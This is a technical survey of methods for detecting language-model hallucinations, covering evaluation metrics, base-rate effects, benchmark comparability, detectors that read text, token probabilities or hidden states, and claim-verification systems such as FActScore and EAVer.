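# Detecting hallucinations from a language model's output, its token probabilities and its internal states

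## What a hallucination is and how a detector is scored

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time. The text can be fluent and confident but wrong, an error called a hallucination. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as content that reads well but is inaccurate or unsupported by outside evidence. A hallucination detector tries to find these errors automatically so that a system can warn the reader, withhold the answer or send it to a person. It can use the finished text, the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text as it wrote, or a model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes while processing text.

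The word "hallucination" first described machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence, according to Liu, Gangal and colleagues in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025). Researchers working on summaries then used it for statements the original document did not support. Later it also came to mean false statements in general, and both meanings are still in use.

A factuality error is a statement that conflicts with real-world facts, such as answering "Jeddah" when asked for the capital of Saudi Arabia, which is Riyadh. A faithfulness error is a statement that the supplied document or context does not support, whether or not it is true. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true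 but contradicts the passage. A researcher who works on summarization would probably count it as a hallucination, while one who works on open questions probably would not.

The opposite case exists too. A summary that accurately repeats a document's mistake is faithful and false.

Statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts are harder to classify. Suppose the model correctly says who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, a detail missing from the source. Alansari and Luqman class the addition as a hallucination even though it may well be accurate. Liu and colleagues would mark a claim "unknown" if nobody can evaluate it, and would not automatically count it as a hallucination. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) told their human annotators to label such sentences "Not Mentioned",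 which they treat as unfaithful. Two careful teams could therefore disagree about whether the same answer contains a hallucination.

### How a language model writes

Every detector reads some by-product of the process that generates text, so the process is worth setting out.

1. The software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a vector, meaning a list of numbers.
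2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position. The vector that represents a token at a given layer is its hidden state.
3. Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a position draw on earlier ones. It computes a weight for each earlier token and mixes in more from the tokens with high weights. In "The capital of Saudi Arabia is", the vector at "is" can pick up information from "capital" and "Arabia" this way.
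4. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
5. A selection rule picks one token. It may take the most probable one, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities.
6. The chosen token joins the text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that runs many detectors under one protocol, write the probability of a whole answer $A$ to a question $Q$ as a product over its tokens:

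$$P(A \mid Q) = \prod_j P(q_j \mid q_{<j})$$

Here $q_j$ is the token at position $j$ and $q_{<j}$ is everything before it, including the question. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36.

No step in this cycle checks whether the text is true. The model can produce a false continuation whenever its probability is high enough, and random sampling can fail to select a true one. Sampling can also produce different answers to the same question on different runs, which is useful for detection.

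### The detection task

In the basic form of the task, a detector judges whether an answer to a question is a hallucination. Li and colleagues define a detector $G(Q, A)$ that takes a question and an answer and should return 0 when the answer agrees in meaning with a truthful response and 1 when it does not. In practice, most detectors first return a risk score that rises with the suspected chance of hallucination, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system flags the answer.

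A detector can judge a whole response or only part of one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a news article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, but the model's summary opens with "TechCorp exceeded analyst expectations with Q3 revenue of $2.1 billion."

- At the level of the response, the verdict is simply "hallucinated".
- At the level of the claim, the sentence splits into two checkable statements. The revenue figure is right and the comparison with expectations is wrong.
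- At the level of the span, the detector marks the stretch of text that contains the error. That could be "exceeded" alone or "exceeded analyst expectations", and both are defensible.
- At the level of the token, every token gets its own label or score.

Labels for small units are easy to convert into labels for larger ones. Chen and colleagues, for instance, collect a label for each sentence and give the whole answer the strictest of them. A label for the whole response can't be converted into sentence labels, because it doesn't show where the error is.

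### Scores, thresholds and calibration

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of hallucinated answers the detector catches against the share of correct answers it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hallucinated answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 is worse than guessing.

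AUROC needs no threshold, which is convenient for researchers. A deployed system does need one, and then other quantities matter. *HalluScan* (2026), another benchmark, gives the standard definitions. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the loss can be large. Chen and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT, a detector that compares several answers to the same question, on RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers written from retrieved web passages. They set the threshold to maximize F1. One version then caught 94% of the hallucinated answers, but only 21% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated, which gave it an F1 of 0.34.

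Calibration is a separate property. A detector is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a 70% risk, about 70% turn out to be hallucinated. *HalluScan* measures the mismatch with expected calibration error, which sorts the $N$ answers into ten bins by stated risk and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{observed}_b - \text{stated}_b\bigr|$$

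In the formula, $|B_b|$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and the other two terms are the observed frequency of hallucination in that bin and the detector's average predicted risk there. A detector can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving all its scores leaves its AUROC unchanged but may make its predicted risks badly wrong.

### Base rates

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common hallucinations are. Readers of benchmark results can easily forget this. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones, and we run it on 1,000 answers in two settings.

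| | 35% hallucinated | 5% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 350 | 50 |
| Hallucinated answers flagged | 280 | 40 |
| Correct answers flagged | 65 | 95 |
| Precision | 81% | 30% |
| F1 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy | 86.5% | 89.5% |

The detector is identical in both columns, but in the second, seven out of ten flags are false alarms. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, still goes up. It is a poor measure here because a detector that never flagged anything would score 95%. If the detector attaches an 81% risk to each answer it flags, that figure is correct in the first setting and far too high in the second.

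Both columns are realistic. Chen and colleagues list the share of hallucinated answers in four benchmarks: 50% in HaluEval, 44.5% in Dolly, 35% in their own TRIVIA+ and 29.1% in the question-answering part of RAGTruth. They deliberately raised the share in TRIVIA+ by keeping questions for which one large model's answer shared little wording with the reference answer. The share can be much lower in real use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, shows at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking and 20.6% from the older GPT-4o. At GPT-4o's rate, the detector in the table would have a precision of about 67%.

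Those models are no longer current, and the rate also depends on which conversations are sampled. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports factuality tests on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and notes that error rates in them are expected to be much higher than in production. Anyone who deploys a detector needs the base rate of their own traffic, for which a published figure is a poor substitute.

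The problem gets worse when a detector scores smaller units, such as tokens. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) studies detection within an answer, and the tokens that begin a hallucination make up 2.4% of its main dataset. The detector's AUROC there is about 0.90, while the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall, is only 0.36. That is well above the 0.024 expected from random guessing, but a reader who saw only the AUROC would expect far fewer false alarms.

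The precision-recall area can mislead in the other direction. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tests detectors on models that answer questions about medical images. One of those models hallucinates 76.5% of its answers. On these answers, a detector called RadFlag gets a precision-recall area of 0.73, double the 0.36 above, but its AUROC is 0.37, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Random flags would have had a higher precision-recall area than RadFlag because so many of the answers are hallucinated.

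The main argument for using AUROC is that it does not depend on the base rate, but it does depend on the mix of errors. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) shows that when there are two kinds of hallucination, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each is. Suppose a detector scores 0.9 on one kind and 0.6 on the other. Its overall AUROC is 0.81 if the easier kind makes up 70% of the errors, but 0.69 if it makes up 30%, even though the detector is no worse at detecting either kind.

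### Why scores from different benchmarks do not compare

All of this makes it risky to put a score from one benchmark beside a score from another. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks from October 2026, argue that such scores are directly comparable only when the benchmarks are similar enough in what they count as a hallucination, the unit they judge, their labels, their metric and their examples, which is often not the case. They write the score of a detector $d$ on a benchmark $B$ as

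$$S(d;B) = \mathbb{E}_{D_B}\bigl[\mu_B(\hat{\ell}, \ell)\bigr]$$

The expectation averages over the benchmark's examples $D_B$. The benchmark also supplies the correct labels $\ell$ and the metric $\mu_B$, and $\hat{\ell}$ is the detector's output converted to the benchmark's format. Changing the benchmark changes nearly everything in the formula except the detector $d$, so the score describes the detector and benchmark together.

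Belikova and Rykov construct an example in which a single prediction marks part of an answer as hallucinated. They score it against character-, word-, entity- and sentence-level annotations, using the usual metric for each, and the scores range from 0.27 to 1.00. They also use data from Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark that keeps the separate markings of several human annotators for each answer. In its English test set, 22.3% of the pairs of differing annotations are nested, with one person's marking inside the other's. Belikova and Rykov took 376 nested cases, treated one annotator's marking as a detector's prediction, and scored it against the combined markings of the rest. A metric that requires identical boundaries gave 0.032. Character F1, which measures overlapping text, gave 0.605, and Span Coverage F1, which they propose, gave 1.000.

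The last number is somewhat suspect because Span Coverage F1 gives full credit to any marking that lies inside the reference, so nested cases always score 1.000. The paper reports that marking one character per error also earns a perfect score, while covering only 3.1% of the text in question. Even without that metric, scores for the same human judgments still range from 0.032 to 0.605.

A detector's score depends on the origin of the errors at least as much as on the metric. The hallucinations in HaluEval come from a model instructed to write wrong answers, while those in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ arose naturally. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model as a detector for each benchmark and got an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. The HaluEval score is near-perfect mostly because planted errors are easy to spot. Within TRIVIA+, the fine-tuned detector's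 F1 also falls with context length, from 0.725 on contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.504 on those over 5,000.

A detector's score also depends on who labels the answers. Human labels are expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model instead. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this on TRIVIA+, using a detector that is itself a language model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Its F1 was 0.929 against labels from a language model and 0.692 against human labels. Much of the higher score came from one model agreeing with another. Li and colleagues remove many of the other differences between evaluations by running every detector on the same answers with the same metric, but their labels come from GPT-4o-mini, which is given the reference answers.

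## The three levels and where the lines between them fall

A detector's level depends on whether it uses the model's text, its token probabilities or its internal states. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* writes every detector as a function $h(x, q, u)$ of an image $x$, a question $q$ and a further input $u$, and only $u$ changes between levels. The same scheme applies to text-only models, without the image.

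| Level | What the detector reads | Usual access term |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Finished text: one answer or several, with or without outside evidence | Black-box |
| Generation | The probabilities the model assigned to tokens | Gray-box |
| Model-internal | Hidden states, attention or other activations inside a model | White-box |

Output-level detectors use text that a person could also read: the question, the answer, and sometimes more answers to the same question, retrieved documents, or both.

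At the generation level, the input is a record of each writing step. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, write it as

$$\mathcal{O} = \Bigl(\bigl\{(c_{t,j},\, p_t(c_{t,j}))\bigr\}_{j=1}^{K},\ (w_t,\, p_t(w_t))\Bigr)_{t=1}^{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer. At step $t$, the record holds the $K$ most probable candidate tokens $c_{t,j}$ with their probabilities, plus the token $w_t$ that the model wrote and its probability. Goldshtein and colleagues use $K = 10$.

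At the model-internal level, a detector's input is a vector for every token at every layer. Qwen2.5 14B, an open model, has 48 layers with 5,120 numbers per token in each, so a 50-token answer comes with about 12 million numbers, compared with 550 probabilities in the generation-level record of the same answer. Most detectors read only a small part of these vectors, often a single layer.

### Levels and access

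Black-box, gray-box and white-box describe how much of a model someone needs to see to run the detector. That usually matches the kind of signal the detector uses, but not always. In *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, Wilson and Akrout (2026) call their detector black-box because it needs only the text that the model wrote. The label fairly describes the access required, but the signal comes from a second model's internal states. The detector passes the text through that second model and tracks how its final-layer hidden states change from token to token.

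Several other common methods are hard to place:

- Sampled consistency, which measures whether several answers to one question agree, belongs to the output level. The model has to write more answers, but the detector reads only their text.
- Semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty over the meanings of sampled answers, comes in two versions. One weights each meaning by the probabilities of the answers and belongs to the generation level. The "discrete" version just counts the answers that share a meaning, so it belongs to the output level.
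- A model's stated confidence, such as "I am 90% sure", is text and belongs to the output level.
- The probability that a model assigns to "True" when asked about its own answer belongs to the generation level. If the detector saw only the word "True" or "False", it would be an output-level detector.
- An observer model reads an answer it did not write, and the detector reads the observer's hidden states. That makes it a model-internal method, even though nobody needs access to the model that wrote the answer.

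Published classifications of these methods differ. Li and colleagues list semantic entropy as gray-box, Goldshtein and colleagues discuss it among black-box methods, and Belikova and Rykov classify it as white-box, along with every other method that uses token probabilities. All three choices are defensible, but they mean that "white-box" results from two papers may come from different kinds of detector.

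### Signal and timing

Detectors at all three levels can run either while the model writes or after it has finished. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, train probes that run in the same forward pass as the model and flag invented names, dates and citations as they appear. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, also probe hidden states, but only once the answer is complete. An observer model reads the retrieved passages, the question and the response in one pass, without generating any text. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) covers one kind of probe in two settings, before the model generates its answer and after it has processed the answer.

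A detector can likewise collect token probabilities while the model is writing, or compute them later by feeding the finished text back into the model. A text checker can also start on the first sentence while the model is still writing the second.

Where a detector reads its signal limits what the signal can contain. When Rathmayr and colleagues read the observer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, AUROC was only 0.522 to 0.524, barely better than guessing. Averaging the states over the response gave 0.733 to 0.803 in the same test. The low figures make sense because their benchmark, RAGTruth, pairs each prompt with responses from six models. The observer's state at the end of the prompt is the same for all six, so it can't show which responses are wrong. The answering model's own state at that point could be more useful, since it helps determine what the model will write.

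### Recomputing the signals

Suppose someone has a model's weights, the prompt and a finished answer, but nobody recorded anything while the model was writing. They can still recover the probabilities and hidden states:

1. Join the prompt and the answer into one sequence of tokens, exactly as the model processed them.
2. Run the whole sequence through the model once. This produces a hidden state at every position. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, each state depends only on the tokens up to that position, so later words can't change it. It is the state that the model computed while writing.
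3. Read the hidden states at any layer of interest.
4. Convert the final hidden state at each position into probabilities for the next token, and look up the token that actually followed.

If the answer was "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah", step 4 shows how probable "Jeddah" and "Riyadh" each were after "is".

The prompt has to include any hidden instructions and any reasoning that the model wrote but did not show. Recovering the exact probability that the model would pick a token also requires the sampling settings. Numerical precision matters too. When Rathmayr and colleagues ran their probes at a different precision from the one used in training, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

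The text therefore determines the hidden states, given the weights, and at least in theory the hidden states also determine the text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different texts almost surely produce different hidden states at their last token. For a fixed pair of texts, the squared distance between the two states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Real-analyticity is a strong form of smoothness, and it implies that the distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two texts different states. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both texts the same state, and the probability stays zero after training by gradient descent.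 Billions of comparisons on six models also turned up no identical states. The proof does not cover quantized models, which use rounded numbers to save memory.

In the language of information theory, let $Z$ be the label "hallucinated" or "correct", $T$ the prompt and answer, and $H$ the hidden states. For fixed weights, $H$ is a function of $T$, so

$$I(Z;\, T, H) = I(Z;\, T)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Adding the hidden states to the text adds no information. For open models, then, the levels differ in access and computation more than in information. A closed model is another matter. An outsider without the weights can't carry out step 2, so any probabilities the provider returns are new information. Goldshtein and colleagues, for example, could get candidate tokens and probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but no hidden states.

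Why would anyone bother with hidden states if the text already contains the same information? Because extracting it takes work. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. In principle the messages reveal the enemy's plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that someone can actually use:

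$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f[X](Y)\bigr]$$

The second formula is the smallest average error that any predictor in the family achieves when it predicts $Y$ from $X$. The first is the improvement over predicting $Y$ without seeing $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this improvement is ordinary mutual information, which processing $X$ can't increase, but processing can increase it a great deal if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only simple predictors. A forward pass is somewhat like decryption in that it turns a string of tokens into vectors from which a linear probe can read the answer.

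Rathmayr and colleagues have some evidence for this. They asked four observer models whether a response contained unsupported claims, and trained probes on the same models' hidden states. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.166 higher on every model. The probes had an advantage, because they were trained on 15,090 labelled responses while the models were asked with a single untuned prompt. Still, both methods used the same text and one forward pass.

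### Can deeper access hurt?

A simple argument concludes that deeper access can never make detection worse:

1. The signals are nested. Someone who can see the hidden states can also see the probabilities computed from them, and the text.
2. A detector can ignore any part of its input.
3. So every detector that works with shallow access also works with deep access.
4. The best detector in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller one.

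Xu and colleagues call the second premise "optional ignorance". They prove that when a family of predictors has this property, extra input never has negative usable information.

The argument is valid, but it concerns the best possible detector with access to everything at a given depth, and few real detectors use everything. Many generation-level detectors keep the probabilities but discard the tokens. When the probabilities match, such a detector can't distinguish doubt about a fact ("big" or "small") from doubt about wording ("big" or "huge"). As Goldshtein and colleagues point out, no later processing can recover a distinction that the input has lost. When they added the tokens back, average AUROC across three models and three benchmarks rose from 0.72 to 0.79. A probe that reads a single layer also discards most of the information available to its user. A method with deeper access can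 therefore perform worse than a shallower one without contradicting the argument.

A more serious problem is that outside evidence does not lie at any depth of the model. Suppose a minister resigned after a model's training ended. The model may name the old minister with high probability on every run, and nothing in its hidden states records the resignation. A detector with a search engine and no access to the model can catch the error. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, make the separation explicit by writing a detector as

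$$D(y, x, \mathcal{F}_M, \mathcal{E})$$

where $y$ is the answer, $x$ the prompt, $\mathcal{F}_M$ the signals from the model and $\mathcal{E}$ the external evidence. The nested argument survives if both sides have the same evidence. But someone with a limited budget may have to choose between probing a model and searching for documents, and the argument doesn't help with that choice.

Real detectors also have to learn what to ignore from a limited number of labels, so a richer signal can produce a worse detector. In experiments by Rathmayr and colleagues, the probe on the largest observer used 5,120 numbers per response and reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data, but only 0.801 on new responses. The probe on the smallest observer used 2,048 numbers and scored 0.851 on the new responses. When they compressed both inputs to 512 numbers, the larger observer's probe did better, scoring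 0.894 against 0.879.

Xu and colleagues prove a bound that shows why this happens. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the usable information estimated from $N$ examples differs from the true value by at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how flexible the predictors are, roughly how well they can fit random noise, and $B$ limits the size of their log-probabilities. Adding inputs usually makes the predictors more flexible, so they need more labels. The need for more labels is a real objection, but engineers can address it. Rathmayr and colleagues also solved the problem without compression, by penalizing large weights more heavily.

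The hardest objection to answer is that signals change between models and tasks. The word "Jeddah" is the same whichever model wrote it, but the thousandth number in one model's hidden state has no counterpart in another's. A probe from Rathmayr and colleagues works with only one observer, one layer and one numerical precision. A new task can also hurt performance, even with the same observer. When their probes were trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluEval, AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 for summarization, although RAGTruth includes summaries. Belikova and Rykov describe a general tradeoff in which more supervision often improves accuracy on familiar data and makes a detector less portable. The ideal detector in the argument is ideal for one model and one mix of questions, and the argument doesn't show that it would work well on others.

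Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on one model can detect hallucinations in other models' outputs. *External Observers May See More Clearly* reports that an observer model can match or beat the model that wrote the text at locating the start of a hallucination, even when the observer is smaller. This is less surprising given the recomputation argument, since the observer has the text and its weights may contain knowledge that the writing model lacks.

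On balance, deeper access helps someone who has enough labels and a stable setting, but otherwise it may not. This fits Li and colleagues' comparison of 16 detectors, in which deeper access raised the best achievable performance but did not guarantee reliable gains.

### Learning from true statements and from labelled errors

Labels matter even for a detector with unlimited data and computing power. Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues (2025) study an idealized game in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. The game has a list of possible worlds $L_1, L_2, \ldots$, each defined as the set of statements true in it. One of them, $K$, is the actual world. The model is represented by the set $G$ of all statements it can produce, and it hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$.

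At each step the detector receives one more true statement, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check finitely many statements at a time to see whether the model produces them and whether they belong to a given possible world. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if every guess from some step onward is correct.

Their first theorem is that such a detector exists exactly when an algorithm could identify the actual world from true statements alone. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that this is possible exactly when every world $L_i$ has a finite "tell-tale" set $T_i$ of its own statements, such that no world containing $T_i$ is a proper subset of $L_i$. Many collections of worlds fail this condition, including some simple ones.

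For example, take an endless sequence of digits and the statements "the sequence contains at least $n$ sevens", for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. In one possible world the sevens never run out, so all the statements are true. In each of the others there are exactly $k$ sevens, for some number $k$, so only the first $k$ statements are true. A model that makes all of the statements hallucinates if the sevens run out.

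Suppose a detector could always succeed here, and we show it the first statement repeatedly. If there is only one seven, the model hallucinates, so the detector must eventually return that verdict. We then show it the second statement until it returns the verdict again, then the third, and so on forever. Every statement is eventually presented as true, so there are infinitely many sevens and the model does not hallucinate. But the detector has returned the wrong verdict infinitely many times.

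Karbasi and colleagues give a different example, in which each world consists of the multiples of some whole number, and state that no detector exists for it. That claim is mistaken. The number $i$ alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of $i$, because any world that contains $i$ also contains all its multiples. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

The proof shows how to build a hallucination detector from an algorithm that identifies the world, and how to build such an algorithm from a detector. The detector takes the algorithm's current guess and checks a growing list of statements for any that the model produces but the guessed world excludes. To identify the world using a detector, the algorithm discards worlds that lack a statement from its input, then runs the detector on each remaining world as if that world were a model. A world that is too large contains false statements, so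 the detector eventually flags it. The algorithm picks the first world on the list of candidate worlds that passes both tests.

In the second version of the game, the detector receives every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. Karbasi and colleagues prove that these labels make detection possible for every countable collection of worlds. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it finds that a statement the model produces is labelled false. It never raises a false alarm, and if the model does hallucinate, one of its false statements turns up with its label after finitely many steps. In the example of the sevens, if there are exactly four, "at least five" eventually arrives with the label "false".

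Both results assume that the training data contain no mistakes, that there are no prompts, and that the detector has unlimited time. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications strengthen the negative result, since detection should be even harder in real life. For the same reason, the simplifications weaken the positive result. The positive result also gives no limit on how many labelled errors a detector needs, and it is an open question whether the result holds when some labels are wrong.

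Both theorems also concern whether a model hallucinates at all, which is a different task from judging a single answer. The detector in the game can query only which statements the model produces and has no access to probabilities or hidden states, so the negative result doesn't show that a detector with those signals must fail. In practice, hidden-state probes and fine-tuned text classifiers usually train on labelled errors as well as correct answers. The negative result doesn't apply to detectors trained this way, and the positive result gives no reason to prefer hidden states to text.

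## Checking the finished text

A false sentence can read just like a true one, so a detector that has only the text must compare it with something else: documents found by searching, a source that came with the question, another language model's output, or more answers from the same model.

### Claim verification

Long answers often mix truth and error, even within one sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore score an answer by the share of its statements that a trusted source supports. They first paid people to do the checking, at about $4 per answer, and then automated it. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, describe the automatic procedure:

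1. A language model splits each sentence into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each.
2. For each atomic fact, a retrieval model finds the five most relevant passages in a copy of Wikipedia.
3. Another language model receives the passages, the atomic fact and the question "True or False?" The software takes the first "True" or "False" in the reply as the verdict.
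4. The software divides the number of supported facts by the total.

If an answer has $n$ atomic facts, and $v_i$ is 1 when the knowledge source supports fact $i$ and 0 when it does not, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist, born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910."

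| Atomic fact | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was a physicist. | Supported |
| Marie Curie was a chemist. | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics. | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. | Supported |
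| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910. | Not supported (it was 1911) |

The score is 7/8, or 87.5%. A detector would flag the last claim and could show the user the passage with the correct year.

The score depends on how the text is split into claims. A coarser split might produce four claims: Curie's professions, her birth, the physics prize with its year, and the chemistry prize with its year. The same biography would then score 75%, or 50% if whole sentences were checked. As Belikova and Rykov point out, the split determines the denominator of the score, so scores from two claim verifiers may not be comparable even when both judge every claim correctly.

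The formula also gives every fact the same weight, so a wrong year lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. It measures precision but not recall, so a biography containing only "Marie Curie was a physicist" would score 100%.

Min and colleagues also assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions hold reasonably well there, but other subjects are harder. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), FActScore's method of extracting facts is specific to biographies. A 2024 successor, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions and advice, and uses the surrounding sentences to work out what each claim means.

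### Bad splits and missing evidence

A bad split can hide an error. Suppose the biography had the years reversed, with 1911 for physics and 1903 for chemistry. A splitter might produce "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics", "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry", "Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903" and "Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911". All four are true, so the biography would score 100% even though both dates are wrong. A splitter can also leave "She won the Nobel Prize in Physics" without replacing "She" with "Curie", and a search for that sentence could return any female laureate.

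For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. That is reassuring, but the sample is small and covers only one splitting prompt. *VeriFact* (2025) reports more problems. It describes extraction methods that leave facts incomplete or miss them, and its annotators had to add the missing context and facts by hand.

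*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids splitting sentences into claims. It picks out the entities in a sentence and links any two that the sentence connects in a checkable way. If all the entities are connected and no two are more than three links apart, a language model judges the whole sentence against ten search snippets. Otherwise, the model judges each link separately, with the full sentence in its prompt so that it doesn't lose words like "not" or "allegedly". If the evidence is inconclusive, the system writes a new claim about the uncertain part and searches again. Across five underlying models, its average score was better than those of the claim-splitting systems it was tested against.

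Missing evidence is a separate problem, because a verifier can't confirm a true claim without the right passage. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI, a search-based system, that their annotators had marked as unsupported. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. In seven more, Wikipedia didn't mention something that it probably would have mentioned if it were true. Three were annotation errors, including the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which Wikipedia confirms on the newspaper's page but not on Arbore's. A detector that treats every unsupported claim as false will therefore raise false alarms about obscure facts.

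One remedy is to search more widely. When a claim fails the first check, the evaluator in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) rewrites it to make sense on its own, then checks it using Google Search. This can confirm true claims that were initially rejected, but it can't catch a false claim that passed the first check.

Search engines are of little use for checking some claims, such as calculations. In *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train small models to plan each check, with access to search, a calculator and a code interpreter. A separately trained critic scores each plan before it runs, and low-scoring plans go back for revision. The researchers report better results than fixed routines on three benchmarks.

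### A verifier from 2026

In *EAVer* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues train a single model to manage the whole procedure. It lists the claims in an answer, gives each one a confidence of high, medium or low, and groups claims about the same entity. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise it runs a search for the group, summarizes the results in a short memo and uses it to judge every claim in the group. In the Curie example, one search could be enough to judge all eight claims.

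Zheng and colleagues compared this verifier with five search-based systems and six language models without search. One of their two test sets was FaStFact-Bench, which has 6,954 human-labelled claims. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. They also measured the false support rate, the share of unsupported claims that a system accepts. All figures below are percentages on FaStFact-Bench. FIRE searches repeatedly until it can judge a claim. *VeriFastScore* (2025) searches sentence by sentence and uses one fine-tuned model to extract and judge the claims.

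| System | Macro-F1 | False support rate | F1 for extracting claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no search | 70.7 | 61.5 | 72.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 72.2 | 42.1 | 65.3 |
| FActScore | 64.6 | 47.4 | 31.0 |
| FIRE | 69.3 | 48.1 | 32.0 |
| VeriFastScore | 65.0 | 36.3 | 46.1 |
| EAVer, 8 billion parameters | 74.1 | 35.9 | 74.2 |

GPT-4.1 without search has a higher macro-F1 than FActScore and FIRE, which both used GPT-4.1 with search. However, the evaluation scores only the extracted claims whose wording is close enough to a human annotator's claim, so each system is effectively tested on a different set. The result therefore doesn't show that evidence hurts. Zheng and colleagues attribute the older systems' low extraction scores largely to splitting answers too finely. On the other test set, where the older systems extract claims more successfully, all five search-based systems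 beat GPT-4.1 alone.

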